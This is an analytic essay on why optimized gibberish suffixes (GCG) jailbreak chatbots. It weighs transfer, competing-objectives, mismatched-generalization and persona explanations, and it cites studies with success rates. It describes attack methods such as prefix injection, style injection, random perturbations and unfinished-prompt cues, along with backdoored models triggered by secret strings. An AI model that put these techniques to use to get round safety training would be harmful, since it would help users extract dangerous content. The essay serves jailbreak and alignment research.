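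Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute the theory even for images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they found that non-robust features are of little use to models trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. They regard these features as shortcuts specific to one style of training. This objection is weaker for transfer between chatbots, because nearly all of them learn by predicting the next token and could share the shortcuts that this training encourages.

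A suffix can be partly readable. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) studied strings that make GPT-2 produce racist text, and found that the model's internal states for them are close to its states for racist sentences, including sentences not used in the search. The paper suggests that the strings may be meaningful to the model even though they look like gibberish to people. However, the search selected these strings because they lead to racist text, so we would expect similar internal states however the strings produce that text. The paper leaves transfer between models as an open problem.

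### What predicts transfer?

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues looked for measurable properties that predict when a suffix will work on a new request. One was the similarity in meaning between that request and the one used in the search. The others concern the refusal direction: how strongly the bare request activates it, how far the suffix pushes the model's state away from it, and how far the suffix moves the state in other directions. With a the state for the request alone, a′ the state with the suffix and r the refusal direction, the push is

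push = a · r − a′ · r

The regressions used 990,000 combinations of suffix and request for each of the four models and accounted for some requests and suffixes succeeding more often than others. An increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 4 on Llama 3.2 and by about 35 on Llama 2, with the other two models in between. The same increase in similarity between requests, as measured by a separate language model, multiplied the odds by at most 1.25. Similarity measured from the attacked model's own activations predicted success somewhat better but explained less than 5% of the variation on every model.

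This weak effect isn't evidence against semantic explanations, because the study measured how similar two harmful requests are and didn't examine what the suffix means. An instruction to answer any question in numbered steps would work about equally well on requests about burglary and tax fraud. If suffixes contained general instructions like this, the topic of the request used in the search should matter little, as the researchers found.

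The strong effect of push is less surprising than it looks, because suppressing a signal that makes the model refuse makes it more likely to comply. Rewarding push during the search on Llama 3.2 raised the success rate only from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, and rewarding it too heavily made the suffixes worse.

There is much less evidence about transfer between models. The researchers tested one pair of models in both directions, with 9,900 combinations each way. When suffixes from Llama 3.2 were tried on Qwen, push again predicted success, but less strongly than for Qwen's own suffixes. In the other direction, so few attacks succeeded that no predictor was statistically significant. Even where push predicts success, it doesn't explain why a suffix found by lowering one model's tendency to refuse also lowers another's.

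### Suffixes that work on only one model

Optimized suffixes don't automatically transfer, and researchers have deliberately made some that don't. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) used GCG to check whether an app is secretly running a particular model. Their prompt asks for a random number, and they search for a suffix that makes that model give a number chosen in advance, such as 314. An app that returns this number is probably running the model, as long as the suffix doesn't make other models give the same number.

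When the target was a four-digit number, the suffixes worked at least 95% of the time on the models they were optimized against. Other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, gave the chosen number at most 0.2% of the time. Even when a suffix worked on the 7B version of Llama 2, Vicuna or Guanaco, the 13B version of the same model never gave the chosen number.

The researchers had to remove readable clues to get suffixes this specific. Suffixes from the first searches often contained the answer as digits, partly spelled out, in Roman numerals or in another language, so the researchers banned digits and 445 words associated with numbers. For suffixes optimized on Llama 2, other models gave the chosen answer 3.8% of the time with no ban, 1.4% with only digits banned, and 0.1% with the full ban. One suffix optimized on Llama 2 contained "forty seven" and "XIII", and Guanaco-13B consistently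 answered 4713.

Little transfer occurred in this task, and much of it came from parts of the suffixes that a person could read. Without those parts, the suffixes still controlled the original model, apparently through quirks that no other model shared. This fits the hidden-cue hypothesis better than most jailbreak evidence does, because the researchers removed one kind of meaning and observed the effect on transfer.

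However, we can't apply this result directly to jailbreaks. Gubri and colleagues searched for 1,500 steps instead of 500 and usually on a single model, and both choices favor overfitting. Their suffixes also had to specify more. Picking one number out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits of information, while getting a model to comply instead of refusing takes roughly one. A suffix that crudely disrupts two models in the same way would rarely make both answer 4713, but it might well make both stop refusing.

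Researchers could apply the same kind of ban to jailbreaks by excluding words such as "Sure", "sentence" and "step", and closely related words, from the search. If the new suffixes still worked on the model they were optimized against but no longer transferred to others, readable words probably caused the earlier transfer. If the new suffixes transferred as well as before, the excluded words are at least not necessary for transfer.

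Until someone does this, transfer supports only the conclusion that the suffixes which transfer exploit something the models have in common. That is evidence against the idea that these suffixes depend entirely on accidents of one network, but not against the malfunction hypothesis as a whole, because networks trained in similar ways can malfunction in similar ways. Attacks on image classifiers also transfer, though the changes they make to a picture contain no instruction or role for the classifier to follow.

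## Can competing objectives or mismatched generalization explain the suffixes?

Developers train nearly all chatbots in much the same way, and Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to that training in both of their accounts, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. If either account applies to gibberish suffixes, it could explain why they work and why some transfer between chatbots.

### The missing instruction

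The case against competing objectives goes like this:

1. On this account, a jailbreak works because it contains an instruction that the model learned to obey in post-training, and obeying it conflicts with refusing.
2. Most optimized suffixes contain no instruction that a person can find.
3. If a person can't find an instruction in a suffix, the model isn't following one.
4. So competing objectives can't explain most optimized suffixes.

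The third premise is doubtful, since models can recover facts from garbled passages that people can't read. The second is plausible but rests on impressions, because researchers publish selected examples and don't report what share of suffixes contain a readable instruction. Still, anyone who explains a suffix by a hidden instruction has to identify the instruction and show that the jailbreak fails without it. Wei and colleagues did this for prefix injection by changing the required opening to "Hello!".

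The first premise is too narrow. Wei and colleagues describe a prompt that forces the model to choose between forbidden behavior and a reply that the pretraining and instruction-following objectives heavily penalize. Most of that penalty could come from the pretraining objective, even without any instruction.

### GCG as automated prefix injection

The best defense of the competing-objectives explanation is that GCG in effect automates prefix injection. Zou and colleagues took its target, an affirmative opening, from jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. Pretraining makes a refusal unlikely after "Sure, here is", whether an instruction or a string of gibberish produced that opening.

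Separate evidence indicates that models tend not to break off a sentence once it has begun. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, took 210 harmful questions and replaced the question mark with a comma and a cue such as "one way is". The unfinished versions drew harmful text more often than the complete questions on all six models tested, and the models tended to finish the harmful sentence before refusing. Any harm score above zero counted as a success, which is a lenient threshold. "One way is" and "Step 1:" were among the most effective cues, while "Hypothetically," and "Actually," made the models safer than the complete question did. This is roughly what one would expect if the models' responses depended on which continuations fit.

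The reply preserves only the second half of the explanation of prefix injection. The first half depends on the meaning of the prompt, because the model writes the opening when the user gives it a harmless instruction to do so. With a gibberish suffix, we know why the search kept the string, but not why the string makes the model write "Sure". A suffix can't simply be a substitute for the missing instruction, since a plain request to start with "Sure, here's" did much worse than the best suffixes on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

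Even the second half is incomplete, because many suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested still helped when the affirmative opening was already in place.

A variant that Wei and colleagues call style injection might explain some suffixes, but only those that impose a format. The attacker asks for an answer without long words, which makes the model's usual refusals unlikely because they are written in a professional style. A suffix that makes a model answer in numbered points could work the same way.

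*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) defines competing-objectives attacks as those that search for a prompt to maximize the probability of a harmful output. Every GCG suffix meets this definition, but only because of how the attacker found it, so meeting it doesn't show which objectives compete inside the model.

### Is an unusual input enough?

Mismatched generalization requires only an input that the model can handle and that safety training didn't cover, so it could explain why a suffix works even if it contains no instruction. A request with a suffix seems to meet both conditions, because the request is still in plain English and safety training probably included few messages that end in 20 tokens of gibberish.

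But a request followed by random characters qualifies just as well. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested random suffixes on 450 harmful requests. They gave each model 25 versions of every request, each with a different suffix, and counted a success if a judge model found that any reply complied. They also tried deleting random characters from the request, which required at least two compliant replies to count as a success. The table gives results with a system prompt that encourages safety.

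| Model | Request alone | Gain from random suffixes | Gain from random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.2% | 2.7 points | 6.9 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.1% | 3.3 points | 10.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 1.3 points | 8.7 points |
| Phi 3 Small | 20.0% | 5.3 points | 22.0 points |
| Qwen 2 7B | 37.8% | 6.2 points | 20.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | 29.6% | 19.3 points | 24.0 points |

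Mistral is the only model in the table without explicit safety training. On the other five, 25 random suffixes added between one and six percentage points. These gains may be partly errors by the judge. Human raters found that the judge had wrongly reported a success in 12.5% of cases with random suffixes, where it had 25 chances to make a mistake, and in 2.4% with the bare request.

The random suffixes were only 5% of the length of the request, or ten characters for a request of 200, but doubling their length left the gains mostly unchanged. Vega and colleagues suggest that safety training lets a model ignore a block of noise that leaves the request intact. Arditi and colleagues' single example supports this, since random tokens as long as a working suffix left the refusal signal high. Unusual text is therefore not enough to make a suffix work.

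The deletions fit mismatched generalization better. They change how the request splits into tokens, so the model receives a familiar request in an unfamiliar form that it can still read. Base64 does the same more drastically. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a threshold that researchers have repeatedly found for such attacks: a model too weak to decode the request gives a harmless reply, while a more capable one complies unless its safety training covers that form. An optimized suffix doesn't disguise the request, so there is nothing to decode and the threshold doesn't apply.

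If suffixes work because safety training left out gibberish, then adding gibberish to the training should help, and this prediction also partly holds. Vega and colleagues tested a version of the Zephyr model that its developers had trained against 20-token GCG suffixes. It complied less often with harmful requests that carried random suffixes, and became safer as the suffixes grew longer. But it also refused harmless requests more often when they carried random suffixes, often repeating refusals from its training word for word. The model may have learned to refuse when it sees a long string of gibberish, which would protect it without correcting whatever the original suffixes exploited.

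### Predicting which strings work

Mismatched generalization doesn't yet explain why particular suffixes work. Safety training may well extend to most gibberish but not to certain strings, as a defender of the account can argue. But thousands of strings are about equally strange, and this doesn't explain why one works and a similar one fails. If the only evidence that safety training failed to generalize to a string is that the string jailbreaks the model, then citing that failure just restates the result.

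*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a third cause, lack of robustness, to the two that Wei and colleagues proposed. Mismatched generalization applies to regions that safety training left out, whereas lack of robustness applies to regions of harmful text with too few training examples, where a small adversarial change can get past the safeguards. Lack of robustness describes a plain request with a strange ending somewhat better, but it has the same weakness as an explanation, because we would need to know in advance where the examples are too few.

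Patterns may be hard to find even among attacks known to have worked. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced an attack that makes random changes to a request, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, until one version succeeds. The paper reports no significant relationship between the successful changes and the content of the request. Models shown lists of successful and failed versions didn't identify a difference between them. This is weak evidence about suffixes, because a model may respond to a pattern it can't describe, and the test used altered requests rather than suffixes. Still, it gives no reason to expect that people can pick out working strings by reading them.

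To predict which suffixes will work, the mismatched generalization account needs a measure of how far an input lies from the safety training data that doesn't depend on whether the input succeeds. Researchers with access to that data could compute this distance for every string from a series of GCG searches, including the failures. If the successful strings were consistently farther away, mismatched generalization would help explain why they work. If distance didn't distinguish them from the failures, the term would only label the successes without explaining them.

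The account has better support for jailbreaks in general. When Kim and colleagues trained a Llama model to break off and refuse after three kinds of cue, the rate of harmful responses fell clearly for the cue "one way is", but the model became more vulnerable to most kinds of cue not in its training. It had apparently learned particular phrases rather than the general idea of an unfinished harmful sentence.

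In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) studied combinations of familiar attack techniques on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. One technique alone had a success rate of 14.3%, and combining it with others raised this to 71.4%. They conclude that safety training had taught the model to resist the techniques separately but not together, as mismatched generalization would predict. Although the study used 70 test prompts, the comparison seems to rest on seven cases, because the two rates are exactly one in seven and five in seven, the number of harm categories in which each attack succeeded. One pair of techniques also did as well as all three together. Every technique was a readable instruction or role, so competing objectives could also explain the result, and the study offers no direct evidence about gibberish suffixes.

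### Pretraining and reward in one formula

A standard result about post-training makes the two accounts easier to compare. In simplified form, training like InstructGPT's tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ pretrained model)

where β sets how costly it is to move away from the pretrained model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that exactly one model does this best. In that model, the probability of a reply y to a prompt x is

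P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here P₀ is the pretrained probability, r is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. P is optimal because, for any model μ, the quantity to maximize equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(μ ‖ P). The first term doesn't depend on μ, and the divergence is zero only when μ is identical to P, so every other model does worse.

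*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the same result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually starts from a model already fine-tuned on example dialogues. It adds that a reply with zero probability at the start keeps zero probability. The same formula implies that any reply the starting model might write keeps some probability, however low its reward, so ideal training of this kind makes harmful replies rare but does not eliminate them.

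To get the odds of complying, divide the formula for a compliant reply by the formula for a refusal. Z(x) cancels, and taking logarithms gives

log [P(comply)/P(refuse)] = log [P₀(comply)/P₀(refuse)] + [r(comply) − r(refuse)]/β

The first term comes from pretraining and the second from reward. (There are many ways to comply and many to refuse. The formula holds for each group as a whole if all replies in a group earn the same reward, and otherwise needs a suitable average.)

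Suppose a pretrained model would comply with some harmful request 75% of the time and refuse otherwise. The odds of complying are 3 to 1, so the first term is log 3, or about 1.1. If complying earns 0.9 less reward than refusing and β is 0.1, the second term is −9. The sum is −7.9, which corresponds to about a 0.04% chance of complying.

A suffix can improve these odds by raising the first term, which it does by making compliance a more natural continuation of the text. To bring the trained model to even odds this way, the first term would have to rise from 1.1 to 9, making the pretrained model about 8,100 times as likely to comply as to refuse. The suffix can also weaken the second term, so that complying no longer reduces the reward much. If the first term stayed at 1.1, the second would have to go from −9 to −1.1 to reach even odds. The pretraining half of the competing-objectives explanation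 concerns the first term, and mismatched generalization concerns the second.

The formula can also be applied to the rest of a reply that has begun with "Sure, here is", to estimate how strongly pretraining must favor continuing. If the reward still favors refusing by the same amount, an ideally trained model would usually switch to refusing unless its pretrained version was more than 8,100 times as likely to continue. Real models often continue. Perhaps the pretrained odds are that high, but Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes later tokens much less than the first few, so the formula's second term is probably weak for later tokens. If so, prefix injection itself relies partly on mismatched generalization, because safety training didn't cover replies that start by agreeing.

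All of this describes an ideal optimum. Training averages over the prompts that developers use, which almost certainly don't include requests ending in a GCG suffix. The objective therefore doesn't constrain how a real network responds to such a prompt, and its behavior may not correspond to any reward anyone intended. One can still compute β log [P(y | x)/P₀(y | x)] for any reply and call it an implicit reward, but that makes the formula true by definition. The two terms then measure where the odds changed without explaining why.

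### The same suffix on the base and post-trained models

A test based on those measurements would add a suffix that jailbreaks a chatbot to the same requests on both the chatbot and its base model, the pretrained version it came from. It would then compute each model's log-odds of complying with and without the suffix. The rise on the base model is the change in the first term, and any further rise on the chatbot is the change in the second.

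In the example above, suppose the suffix moves the chatbot from −7.9 to 0.5, a rise of 8.4. If the base model moves only from 1.1 to 1.3, the first term, pretraining, accounts for 0.2 of that rise and the second term for the other 8.2. If the base model moves from 1.1 to 9, nearly all of the rise comes from the first term, and the suffix must make compliance a natural continuation even for a model that never had safety training. This is possible in principle. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier work in which optimized prompts made language models without a chat format produce chosen outputs, such as the names of US senators.

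A change in the second term would be harder to interpret, because models also learn to follow instructions in post-training. A base model might ignore a hidden instruction that the chatbot obeys, so a suffix that works through meaning could look as if it had disrupted safety training. A third model, tuned to follow instructions but with no safety training, would help separate these cases. Testing a plainly worded prefix injection the same way would show what results an attack that works by instruction produces.

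The closest results concern other kinds of suffix. In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured the second term using the base model Llama-2-7B as the reference. For each prompt, they computed a reward gap, which is the implicit reward of a harmless reply minus that of a harmful one, leaving out β. This is the second term with its sign reversed, so a gap below zero means post-training raised the probability of the harmful reply relative to the harmless one.

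On Vicuna-13B, prompts with a gap below zero almost always jailbroke the model. Given a random successful attack and a random failed one, the gap ranks them correctly 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the ordinary target loss. On most models, adding suffixes lowered the gap from clearly positive to around zero, and nearly half of the prompts ended up below zero. This is only limited evidence that the suffixes weaken the second term, because many of them came from a search designed to shrink the gap, so a fall was expected. Unlike GCG suffixes, they were also mostly readable, with an average perplexity of about 17 to 19 on the Vicuna models, against more than 90,000 for GCG. Some asked for a translation or pretended to continue an earlier text. Xie and colleagues also don't report the change in the first term separately, so we can't tell how much each term contributed.

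Llama-2-7B-Chat was an exception. Its gap stayed positive on every test prompt, even with a suffix, yet 10.6% of requests succeeded with at least one of ten suffixes. If those were real jailbreaks, the first term may have outweighed a safety preference that was still in place, or the model may have given a harmful reply other than the one used to measure the gap. The success rate comes from a search for refusal phrases, so some of these cases may not be jailbreaks.

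Xie and colleagues also measured the gap in five versions of Llama-2-7B in which other researchers had planted a backdoor, a secret string that makes the model comply. The gap was below zero for about 20% of prompts without a string, 40% with a string meant for another of the models, and nearly 99% with the right one. The harmful replies came from the model with its own string attached, which favors the 99% result. Even so, the backdoors show that a string unrelated to safety or how to reply, such as the Latin name of a houseplant, can reverse the second term. Researchers deliberately trained that association into these models, whereas GCG would have to find one that training left by accident.

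Kim and colleagues found that both Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version produced harmful text more often when given unfinished questions than when given complete ones. Since the base model had no safety training to disrupt, this suggests that the cues raise the first term. But in the published example, the base model ended its output immediately when given the complete question, so the cue may simply have given it a sentence to continue.

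In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) used GCG and reported that jailbreaks transfer from what they call "pretrained" models to versions fine-tuned from them. Attacks found on Llama-2-7B, for instance, succeeded on both the original and its fine-tuned versions for an average of 24.4% of requests. But the original was the chat model, which Meta had already trained for safety. The experiment therefore shows that some weaknesses survive further training on ordinary tasks, but not whether they existed before the safety training.

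## Can the persona account explain the suffixes?

On the persona account, a jailbreak changes which character is probably speaking. That explains DAN well, but a string of gibberish doesn't seem to suggest any character. Marks and colleagues list optimized suffixes, which they call "non-semantic adversarial inputs", among three kinds of behavior that appear to conflict with their account. The others are mistakes that people rarely make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and abrupt self-contradictions about simple sums. They explain all three in roughly the same way, saying that the model is still simulating the Assistant but doing it badly.

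### The intoxicated author

Marks and colleagues doubt that a model represents the Assistant as more willing to comply when a request ends in an optimized suffix. They think the suffix instead exploits "bugs" in the underlying network that corrupt its portrayal of the Assistant and make the reply open compliantly. From then on, the persona account applies. An Assistant who has started giving instructions is most likely complying, so the model keeps giving them.

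A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a reply's opening words can change the odds of compliance. Suppose the odds are 999 to 1 that the Assistant will refuse a request, and that it opens with "Sure, here is" half the time when it is going to comply but only once in 10,000 times when it is going to refuse. The opening is then 5,000 times as likely from an Assistant that complies, so once it appears, the odds become about 5 to 1 in favor of compliance. The calculation is the same whether the Assistant's character or a bug produced those words, so a bug that affects only a few tokens could change the whole reply.

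Marks and colleagues compare using an optimized suffix to getting an author drunk so that a character behaves differently. A novelist might write about a pharmacist who never sells pills without a prescription, then get drunk one evening and have the pharmacist hand some over anyway. Nothing in the story explains this, and the novelist hasn't decided to make the pharmacist corrupt. But anyone who continues the scene from that line will probably let the sale go through.

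The analogy is imperfect because drunkenness would worsen the novelist's writing in general, while the bug would have to affect little besides refusal. The bug's effect also can't be limited to the first few words of the response, since Ben-Tov and colleagues found that many suffixes still help the jailbreak when the affirmative opening is already in place. Marks and colleagues say they believe this explanation is likely, but they report no experiment on suffixes.

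A reader of the post by Marks and colleagues asked why they ruled out a simpler possibility, that the suffix persuades the author to change the character. The reader suggested that the model might interpret the gibberish as a sign that the Assistant should give in to its desire to please. This is the hidden-cue hypothesis applied to personas. Marks and colleagues' doubt is a reasonable first guess about what a suffix means to a model, but it isn't evidence against the reader's suggestion.

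Another reader described an unproven theory that the bug might be interference between concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts can't all be perpendicular. The directions for two concepts that never occur together in training text can overlap without causing errors, but a strange string might activate both at once. If their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, for example, a strength of 30 along one also registers as a strength of 3 along the other. A suffix could lower a refusal signal through this interference without conveying anything related to refusal.

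### How much evidence would a suffix need to carry?

Bayes' rule gives an exact version of the problem. Compare two characters, one who would comply with the request and one who would refuse. Each token of a 20-token suffix multiplies the odds in favor of the complying character by a factor:

final odds = starting odds × f₁ × f₂ × … × f₂₀

fᵢ = P(token i | earlier text, complying character) / P(token i | earlier text, refusing character)

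If the starting odds are 999 to 1 for the refusing character, the factors must multiply to 999 to make the odds even. If all 20 factors are equal, each must be the twentieth root of 999, or about 1.41. In the units of the GCG loss, this is 6.9 nats for the whole suffix and 0.35 per token. Two tokens with a factor of 32 each would also be enough if the other 18 had a factor of 1.

Starting odds of a million to 1 against a complying character would raise the required factor per token only to about 2. So 20 tokens that each slightly favor such a character would be enough, as would a few that strongly favor one, and no single token has to favor one overwhelmingly.

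But it is hard to see why gibberish would be evidence for either character. The suffix is in the user's turn, so neither character writes it. A token's factor is how often it appears in messages to a character who complies, divided by how often it appears in messages to one who refuses. A high factor makes sense for DAN's talk of breaking free, but a row of brackets and broken words could precede either character's reply. Someone who knew the training text perfectly would presumably assign most of these tokens a factor close to 1.

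Newer models may be an exception. Since 2023, papers on jailbreaks have printed optimized suffixes next to compliant replies, so a model trained on those papers could have learned a real association between such strings and compliance. This can't explain the original results, because the models that Zou and colleagues attacked were trained before those papers were written. Later safety training may also have taught models to associate such strings with refusal.

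### Errors that a search can find

A defender of the persona account can reply that a model learns only estimates of these factors from its training text, and that the estimates will be least accurate for strings unlike anything in that text. Even if gibberish carries no real evidence about the speaker, a search among some 10⁹⁰ strings could find ones for which the model's estimates are badly wrong in the attacker's favor.

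The errors don't have to be large. Suppose the correct factor for every token is 1, but the model's estimates are typically off by about 10% in either direction. (More precisely, suppose their logarithms have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1.) If the odds start at 999 to 1 against compliance, a random 20-token suffix would usually leave them between about 640 to 1 and 1,560 to 1 against, because most of its errors would cancel out. But an attacker can choose among 32,000 tokens at each position, and the best of these would have an estimated factor of about 1.5. Twenty such factors multiply to about 3,300, enough to turn the same starting odds into more than 3 to 1 in favor.

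Real errors aren't independent, and GCG tests only a tiny share of the possible suffixes. Still, the example explains how optimized gibberish could work while random gibberish mostly fails, as Vega and colleagues found. It also shows that if the attacker picks tokens for the errors they cause, the suffix needn't contain a hidden message or anything else that would persuade an ideal reader.

In this reply, the model simulates competently but is mistaken about who is speaking, so we would expect the other character to show up in measurements of persona or in answers to harmless questions. Marks and colleagues instead reply that the model keeps simulating the same Assistant but does it badly, so the two replies can't both be the full explanation of the same suffix.

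A weakness of this reply is that its arithmetic would work for almost anything a network computes. If we replace the odds of a complying character with the strength of a refusal signal, the small errors add up in the same way without involving a character. The size of the search space explains why effective gibberish exists, but it gives no reason to think that the gibberish works through the model's beliefs about a speaker.

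One test of the persona account is whether a suffix shifts the odds by a similar factor on different requests, since evidence about the speaker should carry over between them. A suffix that brings one request from 999 to 1 down to even odds should bring another from a million to 1 down to roughly 1,000 to 1. Some variation is expected because the factor can depend on the request. But a suffix would be hard to describe as general evidence about who is speaking if it had a huge effect on one request and none on another with the same starting odds.

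A second test would use two models trained on the same text from different random starting weights. Errors that are accidents of one network should mostly be absent from the other, while real regularities in the text should affect both. Some suffixes transfer between models, which suggests that not all of the errors are accidents, though models with similar training could also share mistakes.

### Corrupted text with no assistant in it

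The replies so far assume that the model is simulating some assistant, but a model can also simulate other kinds of pretraining text, such as computer code, damaged files and web pages with no assistant in them. On a broader simulator view, an odd string could suggest that the context isn't really a conversation. The model would then stop simulating the refusing character without starting to simulate a complying one.

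Marks and colleagues describe a case in which the Assistant did disappear. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only "{prompt}", which programmers use as a placeholder for text that a program will fill in later, the model replied with many lines of Python code. It apparently treated the conversation as part of a script that sends messages to a chatbot, and continued the script. They also cite a 2023 finding that a chatbot asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times can produce text that resembles its pretraining data. They accept that a model can stop writing as the Assistant altogether, but they don't use this to explain the suffixes.

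This reply gives a better reason for gibberish to count as evidence. People seldom end a polite request with 20 tokens of brackets and word fragments, but damaged files are full of them. Suppose the chat markers leave only a one in a million chance that the text is a damaged file rather than a conversation. If each token of the suffix is twice as likely in a damaged file as in a conversation, the 20 tokens together multiply the odds of a damaged file by 2²⁰, or about a million. The two possibilities are then about equally likely, even if the model's estimates are accurate.

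However, if this were right, random gibberish should work about as well as an optimized suffix, and perhaps better, since it looks no more like a conversation. In practice it adds little. The replies also don't fit this explanation. Claude wrote code after the placeholder, as the explanation would predict, but a model given a successful GCG suffix typically offers to help with the request and then does so, as an assistant would.

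A defender could respond that the search selects for these replies. Many strings might suggest a damaged file, but GCG keeps only the ones that make "Sure, here is a tutorial" likely to come next. Those strings might suggest a data file of questions and answers, written by people who never included refusals. This is possible, but the suffix would then have to point to a rather specific kind of document, and the fact that it is gibberish would no longer explain why it works.

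Leaving the conversation format may also not prevent a refusal. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, without any chat formatting, the model changed the subject every time. They report that post-trained models generally resist writing extremely harmful content even outside the Assistant's turns. Results might differ for less extreme requests, or for the older and less thoroughly trained models in most GCG studies.

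Researchers could test the reply by ending user messages with successful suffixes, failed suffixes from the same searches, or random tokens, and having the model continue each message instead of answering it. If the successful suffixes led to code, file headers or lists of questions and answers more often than the others, they would be changing what kind of document the model continues. Researchers could also add real fragments of damaged files and question lists to harmful requests. If the suffixes work by suggesting such documents, these fragments should also reduce refusals. If they don't, even when the model clearly recognizes the kind of document, the explanation would be much less convincing.

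### Behavior that training reduces but doesn't remove

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) presents a theorem that, roughly, some prompt can bring back a bad behavior if training makes it rare without eliminating it. This may at first seem to settle the question in favor of the persona account. The paper cites Nardo's essay for the idea that a model is a blend of personas.

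The theorem treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved source before any prompt. After a prompt s, its weight becomes

weight of P₋ = 1 / [1 + ((1 − α)/α) × P₊(s)/P₋(s)]

By Bayes' rule, a prompt that is much more probable from the bad source than from the good one brings the bad source's weight close to 1, even if α was small.

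Wolf and colleagues score behavior from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), one sentence at a time, and make three assumptions. The first is that α is greater than zero. The second is that the bad source's average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes before. The third is that the two sources remain distinguishable: each new sentence from the bad source adds, on average, more than β nats of evidence in its favor, however many sentences have come before. Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

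(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

If α is one in a thousand, ε is 0.1 and β is 5, this comes to 2.1, so three sentences are enough. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only 1.4 to the length. This is worrying because a much rarer behavior requires only a slightly longer prompt.

The researchers couldn't extract the two sources from a real model, so they used stand-ins. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-Chat to express the negative side of a trait such as agreeableness, sampled sentences from it, and used these to prompt the ordinary chat model. The ordinary model began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted from their measurements. They also estimated that β was about five times as large for the chat model as for its pretrained version. This hints that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but easier to single out, much as Nardo had suggested, although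 Wolf and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture.

The theorem doesn't require the prompt to be meaningful. The bad source only has to be far more likely than the good one to produce it, as noted in the paper's appendix, and a gibberish suffix could meet this condition. However, the proof obtains prompts by sampling from the bad source, which produced ordinary statements in the experiments. The theorem therefore guarantees that prompts resembling the bad source's text will work, but it doesn't predict that gibberish will work or explain why a particular suffix does.

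The mixture also doesn't have to consist of characters. We can split any distribution over text in two in many ways. For instance, we could put every conversation in which the model complies into one part and those in which it refuses into the other. The weight of the first part after a prompt would then be the probability that the model complies. Every successful suffix would count as strong evidence for the complying part, but only because of how we made the split. (This split might not satisfy the theorem's other assumptions.) The persona account makes the stronger claim that the parts are characters whose other traits would also show up in what the model writes.

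### The attacker's side of the formula

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, apply the mathematics of post-training to the attacker. They imagine a program that chooses a suffix s for each request x. It is rewarded for making a harmful target reply likely and penalized for drifting from an ordinary language model, ρ₀. With λ as the strength of the penalty, the best strategy is to choose suffixes with probability

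ρ(s | x) ∝ ρ₀(s | x) × P(target | x, s)^(1/λ)

This has the same form as the ideal result of post-training, except that the attacker optimizes the prompt while the model stays fixed. Safety training and jailbreaking are then two optimizations that change the same probabilities in opposite directions.

As with GCG's loss, nothing in the reward depends on meaning, but ρ₀ makes fluent suffixes more probable than garbled ones. Suppose a fluent suffix has a loss of 1 nat per token under ρ₀ and a gibberish one 11. Over 20 tokens the gibberish is worse by 200 nats, so the program will select it only if it raises the log-probability of the target by over 200λ nats more than the fluent one does. With λ at 0.01 that is 2 nats, or a factor of about 7 in probability. Without the penalty, as in GCG, any improvement is enough.

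Beetham and colleagues found that GCG's suffixes had an average perplexity of about 94,600, while the ones they sampled from a small language model averaged 2.13. Both kinds produced jailbreaks, although the fluent ones needed many more attempts per request. The framework covers both because it describes what an attacker selects for. It does not specify whether a successful suffix informs the model, misleads it about the speaker or interferes with its computation, so it is equally compatible with the persona account and the malfunction hypothesis.

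### Does the appeal to bugs protect the account from refutation?

The main objection to how Marks and colleagues treat the suffixes is that an appeal to bugs could excuse any failure. If gibberish never worked, they could say they expected this, since gibberish carries no evidence about the Assistant. Because it does work, they say it exploits a bug. Either result is compatible with the persona account, so the suffixes don't seem to test it.

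In an example from Marks and colleagues, a character in a story states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the right number, or may have chosen the number for an unrelated purpose, such as sending a coded message. Marks and colleagues say that only the last case would count against their account. But a reader sees the same sentence in all three cases. Without an independent way to find out what went wrong inside a model, one can attribute almost any odd behavior to the second case, a lack of knowledge.

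A reader of the post broadened this charge, arguing that if most of its results had come out the other way, one could have told an equally plausible story about them. The reader's main example was emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code also makes it express malicious aims in unrelated conversations. The post's explanation is that people who plant security holes are more likely to be malicious. The reader said that if the model had stayed harmless, one could have explained it by saying that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better.

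One author replied that the training examples looked too blatant to be innocent mistakes, and pointed to a different experiment. Training a model to use outdated names for birds made it answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. The reader still disagreed about the code but conceded that the bird result was harder to explain away. The reader then asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

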